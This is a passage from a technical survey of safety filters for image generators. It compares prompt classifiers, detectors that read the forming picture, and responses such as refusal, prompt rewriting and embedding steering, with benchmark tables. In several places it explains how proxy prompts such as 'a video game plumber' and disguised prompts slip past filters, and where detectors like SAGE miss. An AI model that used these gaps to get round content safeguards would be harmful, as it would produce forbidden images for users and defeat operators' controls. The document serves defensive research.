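Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for the padding that fills out a short prompt. The result is a single list of numbers, however long the prompt is. A small network processes this list and feeds three output heads (unrelated to attention heads). One grades sexual content from 0 to 5, another grades violence and gore from 0 to 5, and the third assigns a code from 0 to 7 for protected characters.

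The grades let an operator respond differently to different prompts. On the sexual scale, ordinary swimwear is a 2, lingerie a 3 and full nudity a 5. *InGuard* blocks only level 5 outright and sends levels 3 and 4 to a component that edits the embeddings. On the character scale, codes 1 to 5 stand for the five protected characters, 6 for their companions, such as Olaf from *Frozen*, and 7 for all other copyrighted characters. *InGuard* acts only on codes 1 to 5, so a prompt for Batman passes.

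The violence scale is less sensible. Level 2 covers violence that causes harm but no visible blood, while level 3 covers "mild tension", such as a dark atmosphere or a dangerous object that nobody is using. *InGuard* blocks everything from level 2 upwards with two of its five generators. A gloomy castle with an axe on the wall could be blocked and graded as more serious than a bloodless stabbing. An operator who uses grades should check that a higher number always means a worse picture.

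The training and test prompts come from real pictures. A model that accepts images described each picture in English and Chinese, a language model inserted characters into some of the harmless descriptions, and another model then labelled the prompts. *InGuard* compares its classifier on 10,000 test prompts with the two text classifiers from the previous section, which use the separate encoders mE5 and mBERT. The table's first three result columns show how often each classifier gave the right grade or code, and the last shows how often it wrongly flagged a harmless prompt.

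| Classifier's encoder | Added parameters | Sexual content | Violence and gore | Characters | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 181.8 million | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5 | 282.0 million | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| Z-Image-Turbo's own | 5.8 million | 93.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512's own | 6.8 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1's own | 6.8 million | 93.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 4.9% |
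| FLUX.2-klein's own | 15.8 million | 93.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U's own | 7.4 million | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 3.8% |

The classifiers that use a generator's own encoder are better in every column, add far fewer parameters, and don't need to encode the prompt again. But the comparison doesn't show that they do better because the encoder is the generator's own. Qwen3-4B, the encoder in Z-Image-Turbo, is a general language model with about 4 billion parameters, while mE5 has 278 million. The larger model might do just as well in front of a generator that doesn't use it. *InGuard* would have had to test a separate encoder of the same size to settle this. Either way, the operator gets the use of a large encoder that is already running.

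The averaging works better than AEIOU's criticism of merged embeddings would suggest. That criticism was mainly about CLIP, and the encoders in *InGuard* are larger and better at combining the words of a sentence, so the average may preserve more of what matters. Long prompts could still cause trouble, because a character's two-token name makes up only 0.4 per cent of the average in a 500-token prompt, apart from any influence it has on the other tokens' embeddings.

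### Labels that describe the words

*InGuard* also compares the classifiers' flags with the pictures the generators produced. The classifiers that used the generators' own encoders flagged between 95.1 and 98.8 per cent of the prompts that led to an unsafe picture, which is 1.0 to 2.8 points more than mE5 did with the same generator. They also flagged between 34.9 and 46.8 per cent of the prompts that led to a safe picture, while mE5 flagged between 35.4 and 47.1 per cent, so access to the generator's encoding hardly helped the classifier predict which risky prompts would turn out harmless. The rates for safe pictures are high partly because up to seven in ten of the test prompts are risky by design, and many risky prompts happen to produce safe pictures. Everyday prompts would give much lower rates.

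The labels are a likely reason, because the model that labelled the training prompts was supposed to predict the picture but had only the words to go on. A classifier trained on those labels learns to reproduce judgments about the words, even though its input is the generator's encoding of the prompt. If the labelling model marked "a video game plumber" as harmless, the classifier learns to do the same, however close the prompt's embedding is to Mario's. The protected-character prompts in the test all name the character, so the results can't show whether the classifier makes this mistake.

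An operator could instead label the prompts by the pictures they produce. This would take as much work as it does for an ordinary text classifier, but the small network might need fewer examples because the embeddings it starts from already contain some of the generator's associations. None of the four studies tests this.

### Associations formed after the encoder

All these filters can use an association only if the text encoder contains it. The encoder probably contains many, such as synonyms and well-known facts about famous characters. But the image network has its own associations, which it applies after the encoder has finished.

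One sign of this is that generators with nearly the same encoder behave differently. Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1 both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although HunyuanImage adds a second, smaller encoder. When *InGuard* gave both generators the same 2,400 sexual prompts, Qwen-Image produced a forbidden picture for 51.7 per cent of them and HunyuanImage for 76.9 per cent. If two generators had exactly the same encoder, a filter with the same settings would classify a prompt the same way for both, however different their pictures were.

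Fine-tuning creates the same problem within a single service. In the earlier example, a generator fine-tuned on children's drawings learned to draw Mario from "my hero". If the operator kept the text encoder frozen, the embedding of "my hero" did not change, so no filter that uses only the embedding can detect the difference. Once somebody has noticed the pictures, the operator can add "my hero" to Latent Guard's list, or label it as unsafe and retrain one of the other filters.

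Replacing CLIP with a language model may leave more associations out of the encoder's output. CLIP's embeddings should contain some of the caption links that He and colleagues found so effective, but those links may be weaker in a language model trained mostly on text. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* tested a separate embedding for each word. With that encoding, no embedding would combine "video game" with "plumber", so the image network would have to connect them to Mario.

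### Prompts unlike the training data

The other weakness of these filters, which text classifiers share, is that they can be less accurate on prompts unlike their training data. Latent Guard classified 86.8 per cent of prompts correctly when they resembled its training data and named a concept it had trained on. On a set that combined user-written unsafe prompts with ordinary captions, it classified 70.1 per cent correctly. *InGuard*'s classifier was trained and tested on English and Chinese prompts produced by the same process, so its results provide little evidence of how it would classify a prompt in Portuguese, even if the encoder handles Portuguese well.

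Other laboratories also report lower results than the original papers. When Wang and colleagues tested Latent Guard, it flagged 50.2 per cent of unsafe prompts and 14.0 per cent of harmless ones. GuardT2I flagged 71.0 and 7.8 per cent. AEIOU had the advantage of training on a sample from the same collections, which the other two presumably lacked, but an operator who installs a ready-made filter would lack that advantage too. In the October 2026 comparison in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Latent Guard and GuardT2I again rank above a text classifier but below every detector that works during image generation.

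The measured speeds differ even more. Wang and colleagues recorded 168 milliseconds per prompt for Latent Guard and 352 for GuardT2I, compared with about 1 and 59 in the original papers. Such figures can vary with the hardware, the number of prompts processed at once and whether text encoding is counted, so an operator has to time the filter on its own system.

These filters also require access to the generator's encoder. A company that runs an open generator can attach any of them, but a business that buys pictures from a closed service normally receives only the pictures, not the embeddings. The business can build a filter on a public encoder such as CLIP, but that filter would have the associations of a different encoder from the one that steers the picture.

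## Filters that read the picture while it forms

An in-generation detector checks the generator's internal state after some of the denoising steps. If the state indicates a forbidden picture, the detector stops the run and the user gets a refusal. When the generator fine-tuned on children's drawings draws Mario from "my hero", the text encoder's output contains no sign of him, but he has to take shape in the latent at some point, and the detector can find him there.

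### One prompt, ten pictures

A detector that runs while the picture forms can also take into account the random noise that each picture starts from. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) generated ten pictures from each prompt in three collections and used a model that can read pictures to label them.

| Prompt collection | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten |
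|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 21.4% | 56.1% |
| I2P | 32.3% | 82.8% |
| Wukong-Demons | 54.3% | 90.3% |

The prompts in I2P come from a website where people share prompts. A filter that refused every I2P prompt that produced at least one unsafe picture would refuse 83 per cent of them, and about six in ten of the pictures it prevented would have been harmless. A detector that reads the latent checks each picture separately, so it can stop one and let the next one from the same prompt finish.

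### How early the content settles

Stopping a run is only worthwhile if the content is set well before the end. In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a gory prompt for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for all the others, and the finished picture still contained blood.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this more systematically in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations (its intermediate numbers) into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched these features to objects such as trees. For a prompt about men walking past palm trees, they could predict roughly where the men and the trees would be from the activations during the first step, when the generator's own estimate of the picture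 was still unrecognisable.

They also altered the features to see how the picture changed. Early in the run, they could move objects around. By the middle, they could change the style but not the layout, and near the end they could change only fine texture. A detector can therefore identify the subject fairly well in the first third of a run, though small details may not have formed yet.

### Wukong: early features

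Stable Diffusion's U-Net connects the prompt to the picture through cross-attention layers, which score how well each position in the latent matches each token. Wukong, a detector built by Liu and colleagues, replaces the prompt's tokens with seven category words, such as "violence", and reuses the layers' learned weights to score each part of the forming picture against each category. A small trained network converts the result into seven probabilities, normally at step 10 of 50.

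The training labels describe individual pictures, so Wukong can learn that one starting noise gives a harmless picture and another doesn't. In tests with SDXL, its AUC on the team's own collection was 0.955, compared with 0.783 for the best text filter, OpenAI's moderation service. Its lead was smaller on two datasets it had not been trained on, I2P (0.877 against 0.818) and CoPro (0.936 against 0.838).

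### IGD: predicted noise

IGD (In-Generation Detection) uses an even simpler signal, the noise that the network predicts at step 5 of 50. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared plain sexual prompts with versions that an automated method had disguised. The two groups were clearly separated in the text encoder's embeddings but overlapped in the predicted noise. This is an example of the filter-generator gap, since the disguise changed the encoding much more than it changed what the generator began to produce.

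A detector trained only on plain prompts should therefore catch disguised ones too. Yang and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 1,400 plain unsafe prompts and 1,400 photo captions. When they set it to catch 95 per cent of unsafe prompts, it wrongly flagged 26.1 per cent of harmless prompts in the test where the unsafe ones were plain, and 7.4 per cent in the test where they were disguised. GuardT2I, the filter that translates embeddings back into words, wrongly flagged 56.9 and 15.1 per cent.

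Strangely, plain prompts were harder to catch than disguised ones. The disguised prompts were all sexual, while the plain ones covered seven categories, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Two separate samples of undisguised sexual prompts from I2P gave false positive rates of 26 and 6 per cent, so these figures depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. All the harmless prompts were photo captions, as in the AEIOU study, so IGD may also have partly learned to separate two styles of writing.

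Checking at a later step didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Accuracy on plain prompts was 91.0 per cent at step 5, 80.8 per cent at step 15 and 90.3 per cent at step 50, so an operator that uses predicted noise has to test several steps on its own generator.

### CSTI: what the prompt changes

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, from October 2026, introduces Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, or CSTI. It takes advantage of classifier-free guidance, which already runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. CSTI records the activations at one block of the network in both runs and subtracts them:

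D = activations with the prompt − activations without it

Because both runs start from the same noisy latent, much of what they share should cancel out, leaving the prompt's effect on this picture.

D consists of many channels, each with one number for every position in the picture. CSTI reduces a channel with n positions and differences d₁ to dₙ to two numbers:

- mean = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n;
- root mean square = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n).

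Suppose a channel has four positions, with differences of 3, −3, 3 and −3. The mean is 0, as if the prompt had no effect, but the root mean square is 3. If all four differences were 3, both numbers would be 3. Together, the two numbers show how strongly the prompt affects a channel and whether the effect has a consistent direction, but not where in the picture it occurs.

CSTI does this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A block with 1,280 channels would give 1,280 × 2 × 3 = 7,680 numbers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, compresses them to a list v of 128 numbers, and a linear classifier computes the score:

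score = w · v + b

The operator fits the weights w and the constant b separately for each generator and each forbidden concept, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples. None of these are attack prompts. The operator then sets the threshold using a further set of harmless prompts. After step 15, CSTI either flags and stops the run or lets it continue unchanged.

At the speed the paper measured on SDXL, running 400 examples to step 15 would take about 12 minutes, so an operator could easily refit the detector after fine-tuning the generator.

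To block Mario, the operator could use 144 prompts that name him and 256 harmless ones, including some about other plumbers. If the generator draws Mario from "a video game plumber", that prompt should affect the activations much as his name does. CSTI could then catch a proxy prompt that nobody had listed. But the paper covers only nudity and violence, so it is uncertain how well this would work for a character.

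With the false positive rate fixed at 5 per cent, CSTI caught 94.5 per cent of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 85.9 per cent using only the means and 82.6 per cent using only the root mean squares. Using only step 5, it caught 88.4 per cent of the nudity prompts and 85.2 per cent of the violent ones. More complicated classifiers did no better than the linear one, perhaps because 400 examples are too few for them.

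### Seven detectors on the same prompts

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* compares CSTI with three filters that check the prompt or its embedding and three detectors that work during generation. One of these detectors is the detection part of DAG (Detect-and-Guide), which uses cross-attention scores to detect harmful concepts. The test used six collections of nudity prompts and two of violent prompts. Each detector's threshold allowed it to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts. The figures are true positive rates, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

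| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GuardT2I | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| Latent Guard | 40.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| DAG | 49.3% | 54.0% | 42.7% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Wukong | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
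| IGD | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| CSTI | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

CSTI did best in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. IGD and Wukong did worse on the two newest generators, which use transformers, but CSTI's results hardly changed. Its weakest result was 78.4 per cent, on one nudity collection with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The ranking is what we would expect from the filter-generator gap. The filters that read only the prompt or its embedding caught at most 43 per cent, while most of the detectors that read the image network caught at least 75 per cent. But DAG also reads the image network and did only slightly better than the embedding filters, so access to the network isn't enough by itself.

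The detectors also differ in training. CSTI was fitted to each generator and concept, while Latent Guard and GuardT2I are general-purpose tools. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I caught 59 per cent of the nudity prompts but only 21 per cent of the violent ones, which lowered its average considerably. The comparison omits AEIOU and *InGuard*'s prompt classifier, which use only the text encoder and both caught more than 95 per cent of unsafe prompts in their own tests. A fairer test would fit the same linear classifier to the text encoder's embeddings, using the same 400 examples.

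The paper's comparison of layers is better evidence for the gap than the ranking, because it uses the same kind of features and classifier throughout and changes only the layer. For violent prompts on Z-Image, CSTI caught 42.4 per cent using the first layer of the image network and 95.5 per cent using layer 14. A simple classifier can evidently detect the risk much more easily once the image network has partly processed the prompt.

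Two things limit what the comparison shows about real use. First, it counts unsafe prompts, whatever pictures they produce. The text classifier's score is identical for all five generators, which would be very unlikely if the labels depended on the pictures. CSTI's 95 per cent therefore does not measure how well it separates the harmless and forbidden pictures that a single prompt can produce. Second, nobody wrote the prompts to evade CSTI. Some came from attacks on other defences, and somebody who knew how CSTI worked might find prompts that it misses more often.

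### Estimating the finished picture

The remaining detectors try to recover a picture from the half-finished latent. A generator's prediction at any step implies a guess at the final result. Since the latent in training is (1 − t) × picture + t × noise, subtracting t times the direction from picture to noise leaves only the picture:

estimated clean latent = current latent − t × predicted direction

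Suppose one number in the clean latent is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.6. The current latent is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, and the direction is −1 − 2 = −3. The estimate is 0.2 − 0.6 × (−3) = 2, which matches the clean latent. In practice, the network predicts something like an average over the pictures that could still emerge, so early estimates are approximate.

*InGuard* uses this estimate for its latent detector, although its version of the formula counts time in the opposite direction. In its example, a picture of SpongeBob at a computer, the decoded estimate contains a recognisable scene by the third or fourth of nine steps, while the latent itself still looks like noise. Generators that predict the noise, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, need a different formula, which Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use for the same purpose:

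estimated clean latent = (current latent − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

Here a rises from near 0 at the start of generation to near 1 at the end.

*InGuard*'s detector is an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters and a new first layer that accepts latents. *InGuard* trains it first on ordinary photographs converted to latents, which take less than half a second each to prepare, and then on safety-labelled latents from generated pictures, which take far longer to make. On Z-Image-Turbo, the detector did about as well with 5,000 labelled latents after the first stage as with 20,000 without that stage.

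The detector has separate outputs for sexual content, gore and the five protected characters. The latent of an Elsa picture should look much the same whether the prompt named her or only described her, so this detector has a better chance of catching proxy prompts than the paper's prompt classifier does. A test with only named characters can't confirm this.

FlowGuard makes no estimate of the clean latent and instead converts the noisy one directly into a rough picture. Latents differ in shape from one generator to another, so a detector trained on one kind normally can't read another. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, use a simple linear formula for each generator:

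rough picture = W × latent + b

The team could fit W and b with as few as 100 pairs of latents and pictures, without any safety labels. The resulting pictures are only 128 pixels on each side. A filter removes fine detail, where much of the noise is, and one classifier then judges the rough pictures from every generator. The team trained this classifier first on nearly finished pictures, then on gradually noisier ones.

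At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used to train it and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. F1 combines the share of unsafe pictures a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. On two of those four generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. An operator can therefore easily support a new generator but still needs to test FlowGuard on it.

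Yang and colleagues also gave the unfinished pictures to ordinary image checkers, and one checker flagged every picture. FlowGuard far outperformed these tools, but this mainly shows that checkers built for finished pictures work poorly on unfinished ones.

### What an early stop saves

On SDXL, a full run takes 6.60 seconds and a run that CSTI stops after step 15 takes 1.87 seconds. Each stop therefore saves 4.73 seconds, or about 72 per cent of the run. The saving for the whole service is much smaller, because most requests run to the end:

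total saving = share of requests stopped × share of the run avoided

If a service stops 200 of every 10,000 requests, it saves about 1.4 per cent of its total time (0.02 × 0.72), or 947 of 66,000 seconds.

Even this assumes that the check takes no time. All 10,000 requests go through it, so adding 0.095 seconds to each would cancel the saving. Liu and colleagues measured 0.124 seconds for Wukong's classifier, on a different graphics card. CSTI does far less calculation, so it probably takes well under 0.095 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how much time it adds to an accepted request.

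At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, CSTI would also stop about 500 of 10,000 harmless requests, and many of those users would try again. An operator who wants only 200 stops in total needs a stricter threshold for stopping a picture, which would also let more unsafe pictures through.

Published speed comparisons can overstate the gain too. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong takes 1.9 seconds to stop a request, while the usual image checker takes more than 10. But their timings for each part add up to about 7.9 seconds for a full run, excluding any image check, so Wukong may be closer to four times as fast, not the five times they report. Likewise, FlowGuard's developers say their linear formula cuts the time to produce a viewable picture from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds, but Liu and colleagues decoded a picture in 0.46 seconds.

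When CSTI stops a run on SDXL, peak memory falls from 18.5 to 7.1 gigabytes. The operator still needs a graphics card with enough memory for a full run, because the card has to finish accepted pictures.

Lower cost is therefore a weak reason to install an in-generation detector, unless a service receives many forbidden requests. If CSTI stopped 30 per cent of them, the saving would be about 21 per cent. For most services, the better reason is that the detector catches prompts a prompt filter misses.

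### Compared with an image checker

An image checker can catch those prompts too, but only after the full 6.60 seconds. It has better evidence because it sees the finished picture. *InGuard* trained the same kind of classifier on finished pictures and on its estimates of them from about halfway through the run. Average F1 scores were 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower with the estimates. On Z-Image-Turbo, the classifier caught 95.6 per cent of risky pictures from the estimates and 95.5 per cent from the finished pictures, but the early check wrongly stopped more harmless requests, 9.4 against 8.8 per cent.

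So an operator loses little accuracy by checking halfway, at least for large and obvious content. Small details, such as a logo on a shirt, may be harder to detect at that point, and none of these studies measures them separately. FlowGuard's F1 score rose from about 0.75 on the noisiest pictures to 0.95 at the end of the run, which suggests a final check is still worthwhile.

An image checker is also easier to install because it works with any generator, even a closed one. All the in-generation detectors described here need access to the running network and at least some new fitting for each generator.

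### Generators with few steps or no guidance

Many fast generators don't use guidance, so they never make the prompt-free prediction that CSTI needs. The operator could add that prediction at the three steps CSTI checks. This would increase the network runs on a 50-step generator by 6 per cent, from 50 to 53, but on a 4-step generator even one extra run would add 25 per cent. It is also unclear whether the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt would be as informative in a network trained to work without guidance. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* tested the full version of Z-Image with 50 steps, not the faster Turbo version.

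IGD, FlowGuard and *InGuard*'s latent detector need only one prediction per step, so they don't depend on guidance. *InGuard* also tests short runs, checking after 4 of 9 steps on Z-Image-Turbo and after 5 of 10 on three other generators. Stopping at that point avoids 50 to 56 per cent of the steps.

Stopping a picture early saves less time when the generator uses fewer steps, and the check takes up a larger share of the run. Wukong's classifier would add 1.6 per cent to the time of a 50-step run but about 9 per cent to a 4-step run at the same speed per step, according to the team's timings. An operator with a generator that fast might as well let every picture finish and use an image checker.

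Generators that build a picture piece by piece, as OpenAI's GPT-4o does, have no noisy latent for a detector to read. A detector could perhaps examine the pieces as they appear, but the early ones may contain only one part of the scene. None of these studies tests such a generator.

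## Refusing, rewriting or steering a flagged request

A prompt filter runs before the picture is generated, so the service can change a flagged request instead of refusing it. The service can rewrite the prompt, or keep the wording and edit the embeddings that steer the picture. A detector that runs during generation can only stop the picture or let it finish.

### Refusal

Refusal is the easiest response to build and the clearest for the user. If someone asks for Mario on a castle wall, the service names its rule against protected characters and draws nothing, so Mario can't appear by accident.

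Refusing a request that was flagged by mistake denies the user a permissible picture. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4o's image generation, using prompts based on outside testers' attempts to get past its safeguards. Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the checks on prompts and pictures, raised the share of prompts with no forbidden output from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent. It also raised the share of permissible requests that the system refused from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. Everyday requests are mostly less borderline than these, so the system would wrongly refuse a smaller share of them.

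Refusal also blocks the harmless part of a mixed request. Someone who wants Mario on a birthday card for a plumber might be happy with another cartoon plumber. A determined user can also learn from a refusal which wording the filter caught, and use that to choose the next wording.

### How DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts

In DALL·E 3, GPT-4 rewrote the user's request as a more detailed prompt before it reached the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that this step also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI used this rewriting alongside text classifiers, blocklists, an image checker and refusals by ChatGPT.

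In one of the card's examples, a user asked for a famous basketball player as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. The rewriter replaced his name with "a professional basketball player" and kept the rest. An early version of the generator sometimes drew public figures even after such changes, so the rewritten prompt could in effect act as a proxy prompt. OpenAI responded by adding refusals, a longer blocklist and an image checker for public figures.

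It then tested the system on 500 prompts from early users, chosen because they were especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent and the image component blocked another 29.0 per cent. A public figure appeared in 0.7 per cent, and the remaining 36.5 per cent produced an acceptable picture. So rewriting didn't replace refusal, and the figures don't show how much rewriting achieved by itself.

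OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning. Rewriting was also meant to make groups of people more varied, and in one early case it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes.

Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* describes the same rewriting in the company's DALL·E 3 service, where it applies to every request by default. Microsoft's content filter runs after the rewriting, so it checks the new text too.

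OpenAI still revises prompts but now gives a different reason. Its *Image generation* guide says the main language model revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text to the developer. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes refusals before generation and blocking afterwards as safety measures. OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on the same foundations.

### VALOR: rewriting only what a detector flags

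Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, present a system called VALOR that leaves most harmless prompts alone. It rewrites a prompt only if one of four checks flags it:

- a blocklist finds a forbidden word;
- the prompt's embedding is close to that of a stored unsafe phrase;
- the prompt combines two things that are acceptable separately, such as smoking and an emergency room;
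- a grammar parser finds a word like "forbidden" attached to something unsafe, which the generator might draw anyway.

A language model then rewrites the prompt, with instructions that depend on which check flagged it. The new prompt has to pass another safety check before the generator receives it. If an image checker flags the resulting picture, VALOR adds a request for an artistic illustration style and generates a new image.

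The checks in front of the rewriter do little for safety but a lot for harmless requests. In one test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 96.8 per cent of pictures were safe with the full system and 97.3 per cent when VALOR rewrote every prompt. The full system changed only 6.5 per cent of the harmless prompts. (The paper's main results give 0 per cent for what seems to be the same combination of models, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

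The choice of language model also matters. With a small model of 1.8 billion parameters, VALOR missed up to a third of the unsafe prompts in a test of negation and ambiguity.

VALOR would probably leave "a video game plumber" unchanged. The phrase contains no forbidden word, and the rewriter's published instructions cover topics such as sex, violence and hate. An operator could add a rule about characters, but the rewriter would still have to identify which words make the generator draw Mario. GPT-4 evidently failed to do this in the study by He and colleagues, where some of its rewritten prompts still produced the character.

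The rewriter has to change more of the description to break the association. It could replace the plumber with a woman in a yellow raincoat, which should prevent the model from drawing Mario but may not be what the user wanted.

### DiSCO: searching for a safer ending

A rewriter that works only with text can't check whether its new prompt still produces the forbidden picture. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating trial pictures while it edits the prompt. It starts only after an image checker has flagged a finished picture, then keeps the user's prompt and adds 12 tokens to the end.

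To prepare, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the generator. A language model then proposes four possible next tokens for the prompt, and the generator draws a rough picture for each, in four denoising steps. DiSCO scores each picture by comparing its CLIP embedding with those of eight safe and eight unsafe examples:

score = ½ × average similarity to safe pictures − ½ × average similarity to unsafe pictures

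A picture with average similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.1. DiSCO keeps the four best prompts, tries four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has added 12 tokens. The first round takes 4 trial pictures and each of the other 11 takes 16, so one flagged prompt needs 180 trial pictures.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four generators and on four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with other defences, using prompts from four attack methods. The attacks' average success rate fell from 32.9 to 18.8 per cent.

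In a separate test on 340 prompts that had all produced an unsafe picture, though, nearly three quarters of DiSCO's improvement came from adding some text and drawing again, rather than from the search. With endings that the language model wrote without any search, 73.2 per cent of the prompts still produced unsafe pictures, compared with 63.1 per cent with DiSCO. Part of that effect may be luck, since one prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. An operator should therefore compare DiSCO with simply drawing a second picture, which takes far less computation.

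The same tool, NudeNet, was also used to select the prompts that needed DiSCO and to check whether DiSCO had worked. The White Circle study found that NudeNet can miss many explicit pictures, so the true rates before and after DiSCO could both be higher.

Because DiSCO uses pictures, it might work on proxy prompts that a rewriter can't interpret. An operator could supply 25 pictures with Mario and 25 without, and the search wouldn't require an explanation of why "a video game plumber" produces him. Nobody has tested this, and it would still depend on an image checker that recognises Mario in the first picture.

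The search can also drift towards subjects that were common in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that the added words occasionally bring in popular characters such as the Minions, which then dominate the picture. On a service that blocks images of the Minions, the correction would replace one forbidden picture with another.

### SAFREE and SAGE: editing the embedding

Steering leaves the prompt's text unchanged and removes the forbidden concept from its embeddings. SAGE, the steering component of *InGuard*, refines the method from *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Neither method changes the generator.

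Both start with a list of forbidden concepts. The text encoder turns each concept into an embedding, and these embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. From it comes a second matrix:

P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

Multiplying an embedding by P keeps only the part that lies along the concepts' directions. Multiplying it by (I − P), where I is the matrix that leaves an embedding unchanged, removes only that part.

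In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, Mario was (4, 3) and "a video game plumber" was (3, 4). The part of (3, 4) that lies along Mario's direction is (3.84, 2.88), and (I − P) removes it, leaving (−0.84, 1.12). The plumbing number drops from 4 to 1.12, and the video game number drops from 3 to below zero.

Doing this to every token would damage the harmless words, so SAGE first looks for the tokens that carry the concept:

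1. It selects the relevant concepts from a list of 34, using the labels from *InGuard*'s prompt classifier. The list has 13 sexual concepts, 11 gory ones, and an English and a Chinese name for each of the five protected characters.
2. It replaces one token, encodes the prompt again and averages the embeddings. The length of this average after multiplication by (I − P) is the token's distance d. If the token carried the concept, more of the remaining prompt lies outside the concept's directions, so d should be larger.
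3. It divides d by the average distance for the other tokens, which gives a ratio r.
4. It computes a cleaned embedding for the token, (I − P) × Q × old embedding. The matrix Q keeps the result close to the other meanings in the prompt.
5. It blends the old and cleaned embeddings, using a weight g between 0 and 1.

The weight comes from a smooth gate:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 1 − a) / T))

blended embedding = (1 − g) × old + g × cleaned

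The parameter a sets the threshold and T sets how gradual the change is, with separate values of T above and below the threshold. Suppose a and T are both 0.01. If replacing "Elsa" gives a ratio of 1.03, g is 0.88 and the result is mostly the cleaned embedding. A borderline word with a ratio of 1.005 has a g of 0.38, so SAGE changes it only partly.

SAFREE uses a hard threshold instead, so it would fully replace the token at 1.03 and leave the one at 1.005 unchanged. It also uses the edited embeddings in only about five to nine denoising steps, depending on how much the edit changed the prompt, while SAGE uses them in every step.

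When Yoon and colleagues used SAFREE to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 35 per cent of the pictures, down from 95 per cent. Recognition of other artists' styles also fell, from 95 to 85 per cent, so steering away from one concept can affect related ones.

*InGuard* compared the two methods on the same flagged prompts. The first two result columns below show how many unsafe pictures became safe. The last two show how often the methods noticeably changed safe pictures from harmless prompts.

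| Generator | SAFREE: made safe | SAGE: made safe | SAFREE: harmless altered | SAGE: harmless altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better throughout, though part of its lead may come from using a threshold that varied with the generator and kind of risk. It still failed to make 32 to 70 per cent of the unsafe pictures safe, and *InGuard* relies on its latent detector to stop those. A picture counts as "made safe" if the forbidden content is gone, even if little else of the request remains.

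With all its parts running, *InGuard* returned either a safe picture or no picture for 97.9 to 98.8 per cent of requests. A conventional text filter and image checker did about as well, at 97.0 to 98.8 per cent, but blocked 9.3 to 10.6 per cent of the harmless requests, while *InGuard* blocked or altered 2.6 to 4.5 per cent. Part of that difference is due to policy, since the conventional system refused many prompts that *InGuard* tried to correct.

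### Where the projection misses a proxy prompt

SAGE runs only when the prompt classifier flags a request, so it does nothing if the classifier classifies "a video game plumber" as harmless. Mario also isn't among its 34 concepts, so an operator would have to add his name to the list and retrain the classifier to detect requests for him.

Even then, replacing one token at a time is a poor way to find a concept that several words share. If "video game" and "plumber" contribute equally to the resemblance, replacing either one gives about the same distance. In a short prompt, neither word's ratio would rise far above 1, so SAGE would only partly clean both words.

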